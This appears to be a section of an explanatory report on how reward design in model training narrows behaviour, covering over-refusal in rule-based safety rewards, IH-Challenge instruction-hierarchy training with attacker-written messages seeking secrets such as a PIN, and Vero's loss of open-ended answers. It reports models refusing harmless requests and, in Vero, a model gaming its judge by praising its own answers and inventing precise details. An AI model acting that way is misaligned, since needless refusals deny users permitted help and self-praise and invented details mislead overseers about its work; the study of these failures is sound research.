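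HiR is more vulnerable to a judge that misses broken constraints than to one that wrongly rejects constraints the response met. The program drops a wrongly rejected constraint, so the response does more than the new instruction asks. But it keeps a broken constraint that the judge missed, and the model receives a full reward for breaking it. The reward also doesn't check whether the response answers the request, so an evasive reply that happens to meet two format rules could count as a success.

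### Refusing harmless requests

The best-documented case of needless avoidance comes from safety training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's first attempt with human preference data produced a model that achieved a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set.

The fault was in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Annotators rated several responses to each prompt, but only about a third of the sets for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example. As a result, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to spoil the final model. The researchers corrected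 this by adding a refusal as a bad example for every harmless prompt.

Their alternative adds explicit rules to the reward. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the probability of statement i, and w_i is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that good responses outrank bad ones. The desired values depend on the request. A refusal raises the reward when someone asks for help with a crime and lowers it when the request is harmless, so the rules themselves penalise needless refusals.

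People who didn't know which model had written each response then judged the results on 283 harmless and 70 harmful requests.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Corrected human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model with the perfect safety score refused about 15% of harmless requests even after the correction. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of these refusals but gave some unsafe answers. The combined score rewards this balance, and a model that refuses everything would score zero on it. The rule-based model's lead on this score over the model trained only for helpfulness is just 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it is weaker evidence than the large drop in refusals.

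Needless refusals declined as Mu and colleagues used larger, more accurate judges. The smallest judge classified 44% of statements correctly on a human-labelled set, and the largest 94%. Safety stayed about constant across judge sizes, so a developer who tracked only safety would have seen little reason to use a larger judge.

### Tasks in which refusing fails

Models can also learn this shortcut when trained on conflicting instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives priority first to the company that provides the model, then to the application's developer, then to the user, and finally to text returned by tools. If the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should keep it secret. But a model could learn to succeed by refusing whenever a PIN or password appears.

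In each task, a higher-priority instruction sets a simple rule, and an attacking model writes a lower-priority message to try to make the trained model break that rule. A short program checks the result. OpenAI's 2024 predecessor used model judges for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*.

In one group of tasks, the attacker makes a harmless request look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. For example, a developer's message might say that the password is "harmony" and that it isn't confidential. OpenAI ran an ablation that left this group out. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

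| Training tasks | Obeys the hierarchy | Avoids needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the tasks that punish refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Also without the simplest tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Leaving out the tasks that punish refusal slightly improved obedience and safety, but helpfulness fell by 16 points. Training was meant to raise obedience and safety, so judging by those two scores alone would have favoured the worse model. When the researchers also removed the tasks with a single rule (last row), most of the lost helpfulness returned, so refusing was probably an especially well-rewarded shortcut on those simple tasks.

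The full training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model's score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks similar to the training set, but went from 0.91 to 0.90 on tasks from another collection, so it isn't clear that the training reduced needless refusals in general.

The model also got slightly worse at ordinary conversation. The rate at which people or graders would prefer its answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these slight regressions, but they use the comparison with o1 to measure general instruction following. By that measure, the model became somewhat worse at following instructions that didn't conflict, even as it got better at deciding which of two conflicting instructions to obey.

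### Losing the ability to give full answers

A reward can also remove a skill that no rule targets. The Vero project trained on six kinds of visual task, including reading charts, solving science problems, locating objects and writing captions. Most have short answers that a program can check, unlike captions and other open-ended requests.

Sarch and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 500,000 examples from the other five kinds of task, and the model began to answer every question tersely. The table shows the model's average score on three benchmarks of open-ended answers and instruction following for each version of the training.

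| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8 |
| Five kinds of task with short answers | 26.8 |
| The same, with guidance in the system prompt and a marked box for short answers | 47.7 |
| The same, with open-ended tasks added | 70.6 |

For the added tasks, programs check explicit constraints and a model judge scores the rest. The recovery could come from the new prompts or from how the reward treats them, and another ablation helps separate the two. When the researchers trained on all six kinds of task but graded everything with a standard checker for mathematical answers, the average fell to 34.3, so the prompts alone didn't protect the skill. That checker can't recognise a good caption, so it rejects good and bad captions alike, and nearly every full answer becomes a false positive.

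The gain over the original model is less certain than the recovery. One of the three benchmarks, MMIFEval, uses constraint checks that also appear in the training reward, and the released model's score improved most on that benchmark, by 13 points. This overlap can't explain the fall to 26.8 or most of the recovery.

Narrow training also lowered scores on other kinds of task. After training on any one of the five short-answer categories, the same model lost between 15.8 and 35.5 points on open-ended tasks. Training on open-ended tasks alone lowered scores in every other category by 2.1 to 7.7 points. Training on a mixture with the same total of 100,000 examples raised scores in all six categories, so the benefit came from the variety of tasks and not from extra data.

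When the researchers added a judge, the model again began gaming the reward. In early runs, it declared that its own answers satisfied all requirements and invented precise details, such as the exact pixel width of a gap on a screen. The researchers told the judge to give the lowest score to any response that evaluates itself, and they report that strict guidelines were enough to stop the gaming. This rule resembles the clean-response criterion in RIFL. As described, it addresses the self-praise more directly than the invented details.

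### Telling wanted narrowing from unwanted

Some narrowing is intended. A developer who penalises test tampering wants the model to have fewer ways of passing the tests. For requests such as instructions for violent crime, OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a brief refusal as the ideal response. Even a loss of variety can be acceptable if it improves accuracy and the user will read only one answer.

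This reply justifies only the loss of behaviour that is unwanted in itself. As OpenAI also notes, a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. A developer can find out which kind of loss has occurred by testing the same behaviour in a setting where it is a fault and in one where it is acceptable.

| Behaviour the rule rejects | Prompt where it should become rare | Prompt where it should remain |
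|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | A maths problem | A request for a song with a chorus |
| Mixed languages | A question in Spanish | A request for an English–Spanish word list |
| Clarifying questions | A clear request for an edit | A request with two plausible meanings |
| Revealing a password | The developer calls it secret | The developer calls it public |

The narrowing is wanted if the behaviour declines only in the middle column, but if it declines in both columns, the rule has removed something useful. A control run without the rule shows whether the rule caused the change. Some of these prompts need to be of a different kind from the training tasks, because IH-Challenge's large improvement on familiar refusal tests didn't extend to unfamiliar ones.

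For problems with a correct answer, entropy and pass@k are most informative together. If entropy falls but the model still solves as many problems when given many attempts, it has probably dropped mistakes and redundant ways of reaching the answer. If pass@k at high k falls below the starting model's level, it has lost useful solutions too. Stories and advice have no single correct answer, so the developer needs people or a judge to compare several responses to the same prompt.

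A model may also keep an ability but no longer use it on request. Li and colleagues' gated model still reasoned in Russian when the question was in Russian, but rarely did so when told to on an English question. A test with only Russian questions would have missed this, so a developer who wants to protect instruction following has to test explicit requests for the behaviour in a setting where the model wouldn't show it by default.
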